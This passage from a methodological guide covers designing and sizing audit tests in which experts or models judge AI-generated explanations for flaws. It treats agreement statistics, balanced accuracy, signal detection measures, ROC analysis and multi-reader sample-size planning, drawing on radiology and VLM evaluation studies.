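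Expert panels may well miss more flaws than they invent, which favours the model. But the simulated annotators voted independently, while real experts share habits. If two experts make the same mistakes, the model can rate them as more reliable because they agree, and overrule a third who is right. For a panel of three to five experts, independent verdicts followed by discussion are the better default, with the model as a check. The model is more useful for large groups of uneven ability.

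### A worked case: people and models rating audio descriptions

Audio description is narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (Do, Barajas and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and VLMs could judge its quality. Each of ten short videos had three descriptions, one by a volunteer and two by VLMs (GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B). Raters scored all 30 descriptions from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as accuracy and timing. The design has the same parts as an audit of a model's reasons, though the task is different.

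Three accessibility experts set the reference scores. They had not helped write the criteria, did not know who or what had produced each description, and worked independently. When at least two experts gave the same score, that score became the reference. When all three differed, the researchers used the middle score. The researchers call this consensus, although the experts did not discuss their scores. The raters being tested were 4 other people with accessibility experience, 21 graduate students without any, and 19 VLMs.

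A rating earned 2 points if it matched the reference, 1 if it was one step away and 0 otherwise. Do and colleagues analysed these points with item response theory, which estimates raters' ability and items' difficulty on a single scale. In the simplest version of the theory, the chance of a correct response is 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where a is the rater's ability and d is the item's difficulty. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The study used an extension that allows partial credit.

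Since everyone rated every description, a model of this family ranks raters in the same order as their total points. It is more useful for ranking when auditors see different items, because it adjusts for how hard those items were. It can also identify erratic raters and suspicious items. One of the 25 people rated much less consistently than the model predicted on several qualities. In an audit test, an item that strong auditors fail and weak ones pass may have the wrong reference verdict, and the panel should recheck it without seeing the auditors' answers.

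People matched the reference slightly better than the VLMs on most qualities, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The study can't show how much experience helps, because it had only four experienced raters and only the students attended an orientation session.

The human and VLM raters differed more in their reasons than in their scores. On one description of a pickling video, a human rater and the VLM Phi-4 both gave the reference score of 4. The person pointed out that the description omitted a canning funnel, while Phi-4's explanation mentioned "noticeable errors" without naming one. Gemini 1.5 Pro's explanation for one clip was that some narration could fit into pauses in the dialogue, but there were no pauses. The scoring also favors cautious raters, since someone who always answers 3 earns at least a point whenever the reference is 2, 3 or 4. An audit test avoids much of this by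 requiring auditors to locate the flaw and explain why it is one.

### Measuring agreement

Agreement statistics show whether panel members are applying the criteria in the same way. Cohen's kappa compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how many items each of them flags:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two experts each flag 5 of 100 explanations and agree on 94.

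| | Second expert flags | Second expert passes |
|---|---|---|
| First expert flags | 2 | 3 |
| First expert passes | 3 | 92 |

If two auditors each flagged 5% of 100 items at random, they would be expected to both flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the items and both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so chance agreement is 90.5%. If they actually agree on 94 items, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. If each had flagged half the items and they had still agreed on 94, kappa would be 0.88.

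The low kappa is a reason for concern, because the experts agreed on only two of the eight explanations that either of them flagged. But it does not measure the experts' skill alone, because kappa also depends on how common flaws are. If two experts each catch 90% of flaws and flag 5% of clean explanations, with independent mistakes, their kappa is 0.72 when half the explanations are flawed and 0.23 when only 2% are.

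In *On the Limits of Scale (2026)*, three people sorted VLM failures into genuine errors and problems with the question, and judged about five in six to be genuine errors. Pairs of them agreed on 87% to 92% of items, but their kappas were between 0.53 and 0.74. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this gap between agreement and kappa tends to appear once one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases, so a set in which half the items are flawed largely avoids it.

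That paper recommends Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to rare outcomes. For the two experts who each flagged 5 of 100 explanations, AC1 is 0.93. That seems too high for experts who mostly flagged different explanations. A report is clearer if it prints the table of counts and adds that each expert flagged 40% of the explanations the other did.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated for any number of raters, even when some verdicts are missing, so it suits panels in which some members have not judged every item. It does not solve the problem of rare flaws, and for the same two experts it is also about 0.37.

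The intraclass correlation, used for numerical ratings such as the number of errors in a chain, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or noise. Researchers need to report which version they use. If one rater always counts one more error than another, the "consistency" version ignores the difference, while the "absolute agreement" version penalises it. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise computing both, because a consistency value higher than the absolute agreement value reveals this kind of bias.

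The figure can also describe a single rater or the average of many. In *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, a collection of recordings that many listeners rated, it was 0.75 for one listener and 0.99 for the average. If a panel's verdict is the average of its members' ratings, the figure for the average applies to that verdict. Judging how far to trust one expert working alone requires the figure for a single rater.

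## Scoring auditors between chance and a perfect audit

The simplest score is raw accuracy, the share of items an auditor judges correctly, but it is misleading when most explanations are sound. If 80% are sound, an auditor who passes everything without reading scores 80%. An auditor who reads carefully, catches 70% of the flaws and wrongly flags 20% of the sound explanations scores 78%. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) gives a medical example, in which always answering "healthy" for a rare disease comes close to the best possible accuracy.

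*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that check whether language models' responses break a rule. In its example, 83 of 1,000 responses broke the rule. Judge A caught 63 of them and wrongly flagged 133 others, while Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Accuracy was 85% for A and 90% for B, but a judge that flagged nothing would have scored higher, at 92%.

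### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and the rescaled score

The remedy is balanced accuracy, which gives flawed and clean explanations equal weight, however many of each there are. If H is the hit rate (the share of flawed explanations flagged) and F the false-alarm rate (the share of clean ones flagged), then

balanced accuracy = (H + (1 − F)) / 2

Any accuracy can then be put on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect audit scores 1:

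rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

For balanced accuracy in a yes/no audit, chance is 50% and the rescaled score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, H − F, known as Youden's J. The careful reader above scores 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, and the auditor who passes everything scores 0. Judge A scores 0.61 and Judge B 0.49, although Judge B has the higher accuracy. If a hidden shortcut leaves no trace in the explanation, an auditor scores 0 however often she flags, because her hit rate and false-alarm rate are equal.

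*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) interprets H − F as the probability that a decision is informed rather than a guess. Suppose an auditor knows the right verdict on half the items and guesses on the rest, flagging 40% of those. She flags 50% + 20% = 70% of the flawed explanations and 20% of the clean ones, and the difference of 50% is the share of items she knew. Real auditors have degrees of suspicion, so the example only illustrates how to interpret H − F.

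The score also shows how well an auditor can compare two models. If a share x of a model's explanations is flawed, she flags a share F + (H − F)x of all its explanations. Collot and colleagues point out that the difference she finds between two models is therefore the real difference multiplied by H − F. If 30% of one model's explanations are flawed and 10% of another's, an auditor with a score of 0.50 will find a difference of 10 percentage points instead of 20.

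### Separating ability from readiness to flag

Two auditors can be equally good at seeing flaws and still get different scores because one wants more evidence before she flags. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the model. Each explanation arouses some amount of suspicion in the auditor. Flawed explanations arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and she flags whatever exceeds her threshold. If suspicion follows a normal curve in both groups, with the same spread, the distance between the two averages is

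d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ (pronounced "d-prime") of 0 means the auditor cannot tell flawed explanations from clean ones. The criterion, c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2, separately measures her readiness to flag. It is 0 when she favours neither answer, negative when she leans towards flagging and positive when she leans towards passing.

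Balanced accuracy corrects for how common flaws are, but it still depends on the auditor's threshold for flagging one. For example, two auditors who both have a d′ of 1.5 can score differently. If the first favours neither answer, she flags 77% of flawed explanations and 23% of clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of 77%. If the second is stricter about what counts as a flaw, and flags 40% of flawed explanations and 4% of clean ones, her balanced accuracy is 68%.

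Park and colleagues gave a VLM three instructions for auditing chains of thought. When asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, it flagged 31% of the chains with omissions and 20% of the clean ones, for a d′ of 0.35. With definitions of the possible errors, it flagged 79% of the chains with omissions and still 20% of the clean ones, which raised d′ to 1.65. A further instruction to look for missing premises would have looked best on hit rate alone, which rose to 90%, but it also raised false alarms to 50% and lowered d′ to 1.28.

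The distinction matters for people too. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory to study how well overseers detect a system's inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that measuring people's accuracy, or how often they agree with an AI, does not reveal whether the AI's design has changed how much evidence they want before deciding.

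However, d′ is unstable when an auditor catches nearly every error. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, half of them wrong, against a customer's requirements. Each recommendation came with customer reviews and, in most conditions, a written account of the checks behind it. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with the most detailed accounts. The false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%, while the hit rate stayed at 99% or above. Chen and colleagues report that d′ was 2.42 with no account and 2.68 with the most detailed ones, and conclude that the models had become more willing to flag recommendations but no worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. That is plausible, but it rests on very few items. The models missed about 4 of about 285 errors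 with no account and none with the most detailed accounts. If they had still missed four, d′ would have fallen to about 1.9.

A perfect audit creates a related problem, because z(100%) is infinite. One common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of flags in each group and 1 to the number of items. A perfect auditor then gets a d′ of 4.8 on 60 flawed and 60 clean items, but only 3.4 on 10 of each. Because the maximum d′ depends on the size of the test, the rescaled score is the better main measure of how close an auditor comes to perfect. d′ is more useful for comparing conditions that might change people's readiness to flag.

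### A worked example

In the study by Park and colleagues, crowd workers judged chains of thought about social situations. They flagged 39.4% of omissions and 15.5% of clean chains. Their balanced accuracy for omissions is therefore (39.4% + 84.5%) / 2, or 62%, and their rescaled score is 0.394 − 0.155 = 0.24. Since z(0.394) is −0.27 and z(0.155) is −1.02, d′ is 0.75.

| Planted error | Hit rate | Balanced accuracy | Rescaled score | d′ |
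|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 62% | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 77% | 0.54 | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 75% | 0.51 | 1.44 |

On the rescaled score, the workers were about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect audit on omissions, and about halfway on the other two kinds of error. They must have applied the same threshold to all three, since nobody told them which kind to expect and all three rows share one false-alarm rate. The criterion c is higher for omissions (0.64) than for contradictions (0.26) because it measures the threshold from the midpoint between responses with and without the error, and that midpoint is lower for omissions, which aroused less suspicion.

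Each worker judged only one chain, and scoring an individual takes many judgements, so these figures describe only the group. They may also understate individual ability. In a group where every worker has a d′ of 2, half might be lenient, flagging 98% of flawed chains and 50% of clean ones, and half strict, flagging 50% and 2%. The group as a whole would then flag 74% and 26%, which gives a d′ of only 1.28. This is why Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only people with similar ability and similar thresholds.

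The workers' threshold also seems to have depended on the verdict at the end of the chain. When the verdict matched the benchmark's label, they flagged 4% of clean chains and 55% of those with contradictions. When it did not, they flagged 27% and 82%. The rescaled score for contradictions is slightly higher with the wrong verdicts (0.55 against 0.51), but d′ is lower (1.53 against 1.88), because going from 4% to 27% spans more standard deviations on a normal curve than going from 55% to 82%. Whether wrong verdicts helped or hurt detection therefore depends on whether normal curves with equal spread describe the workers' suspicion well, and yes/no answers are not enough to test that.

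### What confidence ratings add

Ratings can show where an auditor falls between chance and a perfect audit. Suppose an auditor reads 100 flawed and 100 sound explanations and rates each from 1 (sure it is sound) to 4 (sure it is flawed).

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed explanations | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Clean explanations | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |

The builder can now apply several thresholds to the same answers. If only a rating of 4 counts as a flag, the hit rate is 40% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Counting 3 and 4 raises these rates to 70% and 20%, and counting 2 to 4 raises them to 90% and 50%. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Guessing gives a diagonal line, and better auditors have curves that bend further towards the top left corner.

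The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Joining the auditor's points with straight lines gives 0.81, but this cuts off part of the area. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore prefer to fit a smooth curve, which gives about 0.83 here.

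The fit also tests whether suspicion is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, as d′ assumes. If suspicion is normally distributed, the points should fall on a straight line when plotted as z scores, and if the spread is also equal, the slope should be 1. This auditor's slope is about 0.93, so d′ would be a fair summary of her ability. Without ratings, a builder has to assume both conditions hold and convert d′ to an area by taking the share of the standard normal curve below d′/√2. For the crowd workers, that gives 0.70 for omissions and 0.86 for contradictions.

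However, AUC does not describe an auditor's decisions. An auditor who ranks explanations perfectly but never rates one above 2 has an AUC of 1 but a hit rate of zero if only ratings of 3 and 4 count as flags. Auditors being tested should give both a verdict and a rating.

### Naming the flaw

A yes/no verdict counts as a hit even if the auditor's reason is wrong. In the collapsed-lung example, an auditor might flag the explanation with the invented broken rib only because she doubts the finding about the edge of the lung. She would score a hit without finding the flaw. If people imagine faults in flawed chains as often as in clean ones, about 28% of the crowd workers' hits on omissions and 8% of their hits on contradictions came from an imagined fault alone. Nobody can check these estimates because the workers gave only yes/no answers.

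Chen and colleagues count "right-reason hits", in which the auditor also names the actual violation. Their language models named it in 98.1% of hits, but each error broke a single stated requirement and the evidence against it was always on the screen. Flaws in an X-ray reading are harder to identify precisely, so the share of right-reason hits will probably be lower.

Harder tasks have lower chance accuracy. When the auditor knows that exactly one of k steps is faulty, a random guess at the step is correct 1/k of the time. A random guess among m error types is correct 1/m of the time, and a random guess at both step and type is correct 1/(k × m) of the time. The table shows the score for 50% accuracy on each task, assuming six steps and four error types.

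| Task | Chance | Rescaled score when half the answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed or clean | 50% | 0 |
| Which step | 16.7% | 0.40 |
| Which error type | 25% | 0.33 |
| Which step and which type | 4.2% | 0.48 |

These levels assume that every answer is equally common. If 60% of the planted errors are omissions, someone who always answers "omission" is right 60% of the time, so 60% should count as chance.

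*MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark for VLMs, uses chains with exactly one error each for its error-type task. In a second task, the model first decides whether the chain contains an error, but the current release has no error-free chains, so a model that always reports an error is always right at that stage. The paper describes this second task as a stress test, not a full measure of calibration.

When auditors must decide whether a flaw exists and locate it, the builder can count only right-reason hits in H and still subtract F. Passing everything then scores 0, as before. Flagging everything and picking one of six steps at random scores 1/6 − 1 = −0.83, and flagging everything while locating every real flaw scores 0. This scoring heavily penalizes an auditor who sees real flaws but also imagines others, so the results should also report the ordinary hit rate.

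A chain may also contain several faulty steps. *VisualPRM* requires finding all of them and scores the answers by macro F1. F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are faulty with the share of faulty steps that are flagged, and macro F1 averages this score with the corresponding score for correct steps. Macro F1 has no fixed chance level. Flagging each step on a coin toss scores 0.50 when half the steps are faulty and 0.40 when a tenth are. Balanced accuracy over steps is 50% in both cases.

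Some answers deserve partial credit, such as one that describes the right flaw but marks the step next to it. The builder should set the rules for partial credit before seeing any answers, then recalculate the chance score. With six steps and half a point for a neighbouring one, random choices earn 31% on average instead of 17%, and always choosing a middle step earns 33%. For more complicated rules, the builder can estimate the chance score by shuffling an auditor's answers among items with the same number of steps and averaging the scores over many shuffles.

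### When the reference is wrong

All these scores treat the reference verdict as the truth. If the reference is wrong on 6% of items, a perfect auditor disagrees with it on those items and scores about 94%. When half the items are flawed, the reference is wrong equally often on flawed and sound items, and the auditors' mistakes are unrelated to the reference's, this error rate multiplies every rescaled score by 0.88. Dividing by 0.88 then recovers the true value. If auditors share the reference's mistakes, their scores are too high, and dividing by 0.88 raises them further.

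The ceiling drops sharply when flaws are rare. Suppose that 5% of explanations are flawed and the reference is again wrong on 6% of items. Of 1,000 explanations, the reference labels 104 as flawed, but only 47 of these are. A perfect auditor flags only those 47 of the 104, so her measured hit rate is 45%. Her raw accuracy is still 94%, but her balanced accuracy is only 72%.

The highest score an auditor can reach is higher with planted flaws, but still below 100%. Park and colleagues report that two annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of a sample of 120 edited chains. If the other 4.2% contained no flaw, the workers' true hit rate on contradictions would be about 71% instead of 69%, so errors in the reference explain little of what they missed.

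### How many flags are correct

A hospital or company that uses auditors will see their flags without knowing which are right. If a share p of explanations is flawed, the share of flags that are correct is

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

If 5% of explanations are flawed, 1,000 explanations contain 50 flawed ones. At the crowd workers' rates for omissions, auditors flag about 20 of those and 147 clean ones, so only 12% of their flags are correct. They pass the other 30, so 3.6% of the explanations they pass are flawed, compared with 5% before the audit.

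| Share of explanations that are flawed | Correct flags, omission rates | Correct flags, contradiction rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 82% |
| 20% | 39% | 53% |
| 5% | 12% | 19% |

These figures assume that auditors flag at the same rates when flaws are rare. People tend to demand more evidence before reporting rare targets, so in practice auditors may have a lower false-alarm rate but miss a larger share of flaws.

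Rereading the flagged items is one way to reduce false flags. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that radiologists in the 1940s were troubled to find they sometimes disagreed about how to classify the same X-ray. After researchers traced part of the disagreement to different thresholds, radiologists were told to read all images leniently and then reread the positive ones strictly. If a second auditor with the same omission rates independently rereads every flag, 25% of the remaining flags are correct, up from 12%. But the pair catches only 16% of the flaws, because neither auditor is lenient and the method needs a first reader who misses few flaws.

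Whether an audit is worthwhile depends on how harmful its mistakes are, which balanced accuracy doesn't take into account. Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A to Judge B because they want to compare how often different models break a rule, and balanced accuracy suits that purpose. For screening responses, Judge A makes 16 fewer misses but 64 more false flags, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than four times as harmful as a false flag. For the omission auditors at 5%, the audit is worthwhile only if missing a flaw is more than about seven and a half times as harmful as a false flag, even before counting the auditors' time.

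## How many auditors and how many explanations

A group that gets 12 of 20 judgements right scores 60%, but people who were only guessing would do at least that well a quarter of the time. The number of judgements needed to rule out guessing depends on how accurate the auditors are. This number is easiest to calculate when each judgement comes from a different person looking at a different explanation, because the judgements are then independent.

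### Independent judgements

Suppose half the explanations are flawed, so guessing gives 50%. If the auditors' true accuracy is p, their score over n judgements varies from one test to the next with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For guessers this is 0.5/√n. A score is significant at the two-sided 5% level if it is more than 1.96 of the guessers' standard deviations from 50%. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold (80% power), the auditors' true accuracy has to lie another 0.842 of their own standard deviations above it:

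p − 0.5 = 1.96 × 0.5/√n + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for n gives

n = [(0.98 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

This comes to 783 judgements for a true accuracy of 55%, 194 for 60% and 47 for 70%. Halving the gap between true accuracy and chance roughly quadruples the number of judgements.

A test that can rule out guessing may still give only a rough estimate of how good the auditors are. If they get 33 of 47 verdicts right, or 70%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 81%, which is 0.12 to 0.63 on the rescaled score. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side of 70% takes about 323 independent judgements.

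### Why 400 judgements can be worth 84

Experts are scarce, so in practice each one judges many explanations, and several experts judge each explanation. The judgements in this crossed design are not independent, because a careless auditor makes mistakes on many explanations and many auditors miss the same subtle flaw. Ten verdicts on one subtle flaw are good evidence of how hard that flaw is to detect, but weak evidence of how well auditors detect flaws in general.

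If *a* auditors each judge the same *k* explanations, the variance of their average score is

σ² × [A/a + I/k + (1 − A − I)/(ak)]

Here σ² is the variance of a single judgement, A is the share of that variance due to differences between auditors, and I is the share due to differences between items. The rest comes from other sources, such as the difficulty a particular auditor has with a particular item. Dividing 1 by the expression in square brackets gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent judgements that would give an equally precise estimate.

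If A = 5%, I = 20% and average accuracy is 70%, auditors' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and the share of auditors who judge an item correctly has a standard deviation of about 20 points across items. If 10 auditors each judge the same 40 items, the bracket is 0.05/10 + 0.20/40 + 0.75/400 = 0.0119, so the 400 judgements give about as much information as 84 independent ones. The confidence interval around 70% is then about 10 points either way, whereas an analyst who treated all 400 judgements as independent would report 4.5 points.

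| Auditors | 20 items | 40 items | 120 items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 53 | 77 | 100 |
| 10 | 53 | 84 | 137 | 200 |
| 20 | 70 | 119 | 223 | 400 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 200 | 600 | no limit |

The last row and column show upper limits. With 40 items, judgements from any number of auditors are equivalent to at most 200 independent judgements, because the 40 items may happen to be unusually easy or hard. With ten auditors, the limit is also 200, however many items they judge.

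These shares are assumptions, and a builder should replace them with estimates from a pilot. If items accounted for 40% of the variance instead of 20%, the same 10 auditors and 40 items would give only as much precision as 61 independent judgements.

Psychologists have the same problem when participants respond to a set of faces. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) describe researchers who want conclusions that hold for other participants and other faces. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* advises psychologists to repeat such experiments with new items as well as new participants, and adds that the repeat often needs more items than the original. Likewise, anyone repeating an audit test should write new explanations as well as recruit new auditors.

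### Methods built for readers and cases

Radiologists often compare two kinds of image with crossed tests, which they call multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) studies. The two most common ways to analyze these studies are the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method and the Obuchowski-Rockette method. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain that Hillis and colleagues have since improved and unified the two methods, and that the second includes the first as a special case.

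The Obuchowski-Rockette method analyzes each reader's overall score in each condition, so it suits measures such as AUC that are calculated from many verdicts. In an audit test, the two conditions might be reading explanations with and without software that highlights part of the image. The analyst calculates every reader's score in both conditions, then estimates how much those scores would vary with a different set of cases, for example by using the jackknife, which leaves out one case at a time and recalculates. Because everyone read the same cases, some of this variation is common to all the readers, and the analyst estimates that part too. The analyst then compares the average difference between conditions with the combined variation from readers and cases.

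Power rises with a quantity λ. For r readers and a true difference d, in simplified notation,

λ = r d² / (V + (r − 1)C)

V is the variance of one reader's measured difference between the conditions. C is the covariance between two readers' differences, which arises because they read the same cases. As r grows, λ approaches d²/C, so more readers cannot make up for too few cases.

Hillis and Schartz illustrate this with a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the wall of the aorta on two kinds of MRI from 114 patients, 45 of whom had a tear. For 80% power to detect an AUC difference of 0.05, a similar study would need 213 patients with five readers, 170 with six and 134 with eight. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. Based on the study's estimates, unlimited readers would give about 93% power with 114 patients but about 63% with 50.

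Those numbers are for conclusions about radiologists and patients in general. If the conclusion covers only the five radiologists who took part, 126 patients are enough. If it covers radiologists in general but only the patients whose images they read, the estimate is 166. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any claim about readers in general. They also ask researchers to state which populations their conclusions cover, and complain that many researchers don't.

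For yes/no verdicts, the usual choice is a mixed-effects logistic model:

log-odds of a correct verdict = overall level + auditor's ability + item's easiness

A mixed-effects model treats the auditors and the items as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. It can handle missing verdicts and include other influences, such as the auditor's training or the type of flaw. It also works well alongside Obuchowski and Rockette's method. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used that method for the area under the ROC curve and mixed-effects models for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.

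No simple formula gives the power of a logistic model with crossed auditors and items, so builders estimate it by simulation.

1. Choose the average accuracy to detect and the spread of auditors and items. For an average of 70% with the 5% and 20% shares, the standard deviations are roughly 0.6 for auditors and 1.2 for items on the log-odds scale.

2. Draw imaginary auditors and items with that spread, and generate a right or wrong verdict for every pair.

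3. Analyse the invented data exactly as planned for the real data, and record whether the result is significant.

4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The share of significant results is the power.

*Power Analyses*, a workshop on the statistical language R, teaches this approach for crossed subjects and items. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating* shows how to use estimates from an Obuchowski-Rockette analysis to simulate ratings instead of verdicts. In its example, doubling the number of cases halved the error variance of readers' scores but left the true differences between readers unchanged.

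Published tables give a first estimate without simulation. Obuchowski and Hillis (2011), in *Sample size tables for computer-aided detection studies*, list the numbers of patients and readers for studies in which one patient can have several findings, much as one explanation can have several faulty steps. The tables use ballpark values from two large studies of detection software, so they are only a rough guide to audits of text. Designers with no pilot data can also use Robert's R package, *Sample Size Estimations for Planning Multi-Reader Multi-Case (MRMC) Studies Without Pilot Data*.

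The US FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives advice on reader studies of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, but sets no minimum study size. The FDA asks manufacturers to justify the numbers of readers and cases on statistical and clinical grounds and to fix the analysis in advance. Confidence intervals should reflect variation among readers and cases and, where appropriate, uncertainty in the reference. If readers see the same cases twice, the sessions should be at least four weeks apart so that they don't remember the first. These recommendations are non-binding and don't cover explanations, but someone designing an audit test could adopt all of them.

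Even a stated justification for the number of readers can be weak. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* had 17 readers (4 consultants, 4 senior radiologists and 9 residents) and 500 cases, half of them malignant. It supports its choice of reader numbers by citing Hillis and Schartz's advice to use at least four readers. That advice is about generalising to other readers and does not establish that four consultants are enough to detect any particular difference.

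### Flawed items are the bottleneck

A hit rate depends only on the flawed explanations. If 5% of a set of 120 are flawed, the hit rate is based on six items. With an item share of 20%, it can then be no more precise than a rate based on 30 independent judgements, however many auditors take part.

AUC estimates also become less precise when few items are flawed, although AUC uses both flawed and clean items. Hillis and Schartz give a formula by Obuchowski for the error in one reader's AUC. By this formula, the standard error for an auditor with a true AUC of 0.85 is 0.040 with 60 flawed and 60 clean items, but 0.075 with 12 flawed and 108 clean. With only 12 flawed items, no number of extra clean items would bring it below 0.073.

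Splitting the flaws by type creates the same shortage. If a test has 60 flawed items divided equally among false observations, bad inferences and contradictions, each type's hit rate is based on 20 items. Ten auditors then give the equivalent of 53 independent judgements per type, too few to rank types whose hit rates differ by about ten points or less.

Even a large medical trial can include few wrong diagnoses for experts to catch. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 radiologists, each of whom diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two images. Some of them also saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, which was right for 80% of the patients and wrong for only four.

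The 23 radiologists who received this advice made 92 diagnoses on those four cases, and 28 of the diagnoses (30.4%) matched GPT-4's wrong diagnosis. If the 92 diagnoses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 21% to 40%. With the 5% and 20% shares, they are equivalent to only about 17 independent diagnoses, and the interval widens to 8% to 53%. That interval is still too narrow because it treats the item share as known. If the variation between cases is estimated from the four cases themselves, the interval runs from zero to about two-thirds.

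A simpler calculation avoids assumptions about the shares. Suppose most of the radiologists had rejected the advice in all four cases. If wrong advice in general were as likely as not to persuade most radiologists, all four cases would go the same way one time in eight. So no result from four cases can be significant at the 5% level when the cases are the unit of analysis. Significance requires at least six cases, and with exactly six, all of them must agree.

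The four cases show that many radiologists can reject wrong step-by-step advice for at least some patients, but four cases are too few to establish how often they would do so with others. Comparing the trial's formats is even harder, because GPT-4 was wrong in five cases when it gave a plain answer, and its first choice was wrong in seven when it listed alternatives. The override rates therefore come partly from different cases. Spitzer and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone can check whether one case accounts for most of the 28 errors.

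Their main result, on overall diagnostic accuracy, is better supported because it uses all 20 cases and every group saw the same patients. The analysis averages each radiologist's accuracy over the cases and then compares radiologists. In Hillis and Schartz's terms, this treats cases as fixed, so it supports conclusions about other radiologists, but only on these 20 patients. A mixed-effects model that allowed for variation between cases gave consistent results.

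The researchers would have needed 300 cases to include 60 wrong explanations at GPT-4's error rate. Planting flaws, or choosing cases where the model is known to fail, takes much less work.

### One judgement each or many

Park and colleagues instead had 800 people each judge one chain of thought. They used 400 scenarios, each with two possible verdicts, so no two people saw exactly the same item. If two judgements of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.20, the 800 judgements would give as much information as about 667 independent ones. Twenty people judging 40 items would also make 800 judgements, but these would give only as much information as 119 independent ones.

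Their published intervals are about as wide as this suggests. The interval for omissions runs from 32.6% to 46.6%, which is close to what 200 independent judgements would give, although the sample is four times that size.

The number of items matters as much as the number of people. If 800 people each judged one of only 40 items, their judgements would provide only as much information as 167 independent ones. Having each person judge a single item also rules out learning, fatigue and the chance that one flaw alerts an auditor to the next.

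Collecting one judgement per person suits crowd workers better than experts, because recruiting an expert and explaining the task may take longer than the judgement itself. Spitzer and colleagues had 156 consenting participants through a market research firm and ended with 101. Few audit tests could recruit 800 radiologists. A test with one judgement per person also can't measure how much auditors differ.

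For most expert tests, dividing the items among groups of auditors works better than giving every auditor the same items or giving each auditor different ones. Suppose 20 auditors can each judge 60 items. If all of them judge the same 60, their 1,200 judgements are as precise as 155 independent ones. If the builder divides 240 items into four sets of 60 and gives each set to five auditors, the same number of judgements is as precise as 253 independent ones, but the builder has to write and verify 180 more items. The FDA correctly says that a fully crossed design, in which every auditor judges every item, gives the most power for a given number of cases, but dividing the items can give more power for a given amount of reading time. Every set should have the same mix of flaws, and the builder should assign auditors to sets at random.

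### Sizes for three kinds of test

The table below assumes the 5% and 20% shares. It also assumes that half the items are flawed and that each auditor judges every item, spending five minutes on each. "Detects" means detects with 80% power at the two-sided 5% significance level. The calculations allow for the uncertainty from having few auditors.

| Purpose | Auditors | Items | Hours per auditor | Detects | 95% interval around a 70% hit rate |
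|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 5 | 40 | 3.3 | Accuracy of 72% or more | ±17 points |
| Test against chance | 10 | 40 | 3.3 | Accuracy of 66% or more | ±13 points |
| Finer test against chance | 20 | 120 | 10 | Accuracy of 60% or more | ±7 points |
| Two groups, large difference | 10 per group | 120 | 10 | 15-point difference | ±9 points in each group |
| Two groups, moderate difference | 23 per group | 120 | 10 | 10-point difference | ±7 points in each group |

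The builder uses the pilot to find unclear instructions and broken items, time the task and estimate the variance shares. Five auditors give only a rough idea of how much auditors differ, so the builder should plan the main test for a larger share of variance from auditors than the pilot estimate. Pilot participants have already seen the pilot items and should not judge them again in the main test.

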